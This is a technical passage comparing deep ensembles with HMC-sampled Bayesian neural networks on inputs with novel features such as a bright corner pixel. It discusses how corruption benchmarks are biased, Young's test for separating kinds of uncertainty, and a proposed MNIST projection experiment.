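Networks that fit the same training data can differ in ways that HMC samples reveal and an ordinary ensemble does not. HMC samples also reveal differences caused by irrelevant pixels, and we can't use the training data to distinguish the two kinds of difference.

Suppose there are two classes, and a corner pixel is black in every training image but bright in a test image. The ensemble ignores the pixel and assigns a probability of 0.95 to the class suggested by the rest of the image. The BNN average assigns that class 0.65. The pixel may be dirt or a mark that reverses the label.

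| What the bright pixel is | Ensemble log-likelihood | BNN log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | −0.05 | −0.43 |
| A mark that reverses the label | −3.00 | −1.05 |

With these numbers, the ensemble has the better expected log-likelihood if the chance of dirt is above about 84%. Almost anyone would put the chance that noise or fog leaves a photograph's label unchanged far higher than that, but they might not for an unfamiliar mark on a medical scan. The corruption benchmarks keep the original labels, so they contain only corruptions that leave the label unchanged. They therefore favor methods that ignore new features, and they can't measure how much this hurts predictions when a new feature matters.

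No published method appears to separate the two kinds of disagreement in HMC samples. The closest comes from Young, who distinguishes uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. The accompanying test involves collecting more ordinary training data and checking whether the uncertainty falls. If it falls significantly, the test rejects the hypothesis that all of the uncertainty needs data from elsewhere. In two control experiments of ten runs each, the test rejected this hypothesis in no runs of the first and all runs of the second, as intended. But only data from elsewhere can remove uncertainty about a dead pixel's weight, whether or not the pixel matters, so the test can't identify irrelevant pixels.

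Young's result also limits where a common check on uncertainty estimates applies. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) requires a model's measured uncertainty about the right function to fall as the training set grows and to rise as the model becomes more expressive. Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks often violated both requirements, which the paper attributes to poor approximation of the posterior. That explanation is plausible for ordinary test inputs. But Young proves that, for inputs about which the training data provide no information, the exact uncertainty on average never falls, and generally rises, as ordinary data accumulate, so a failure to fall there is not evidence of a poor approximation.

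An experiment could locate the source of the disagreement by projecting each noisy MNIST digit onto the subspace that contains the training images and comparing the disagreement between HMC samples before and after. Any disagreement that the projection removes comes from directions in the first-layer weights that the training data don't constrain. If the remaining disagreement predicted errors better than the original did, the projection would have removed mostly irrelevant differences.

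Deciding whether a particular free direction matters requires labelled examples that vary along it, or knowledge from outside the data. Training on noisy copies of images with their labels unchanged supplies the knowledge that noise is irrelevant. A large enough set of ordinary data may also include a few useful examples. If one image in 10,000 has a bright corner, a random training set of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none.
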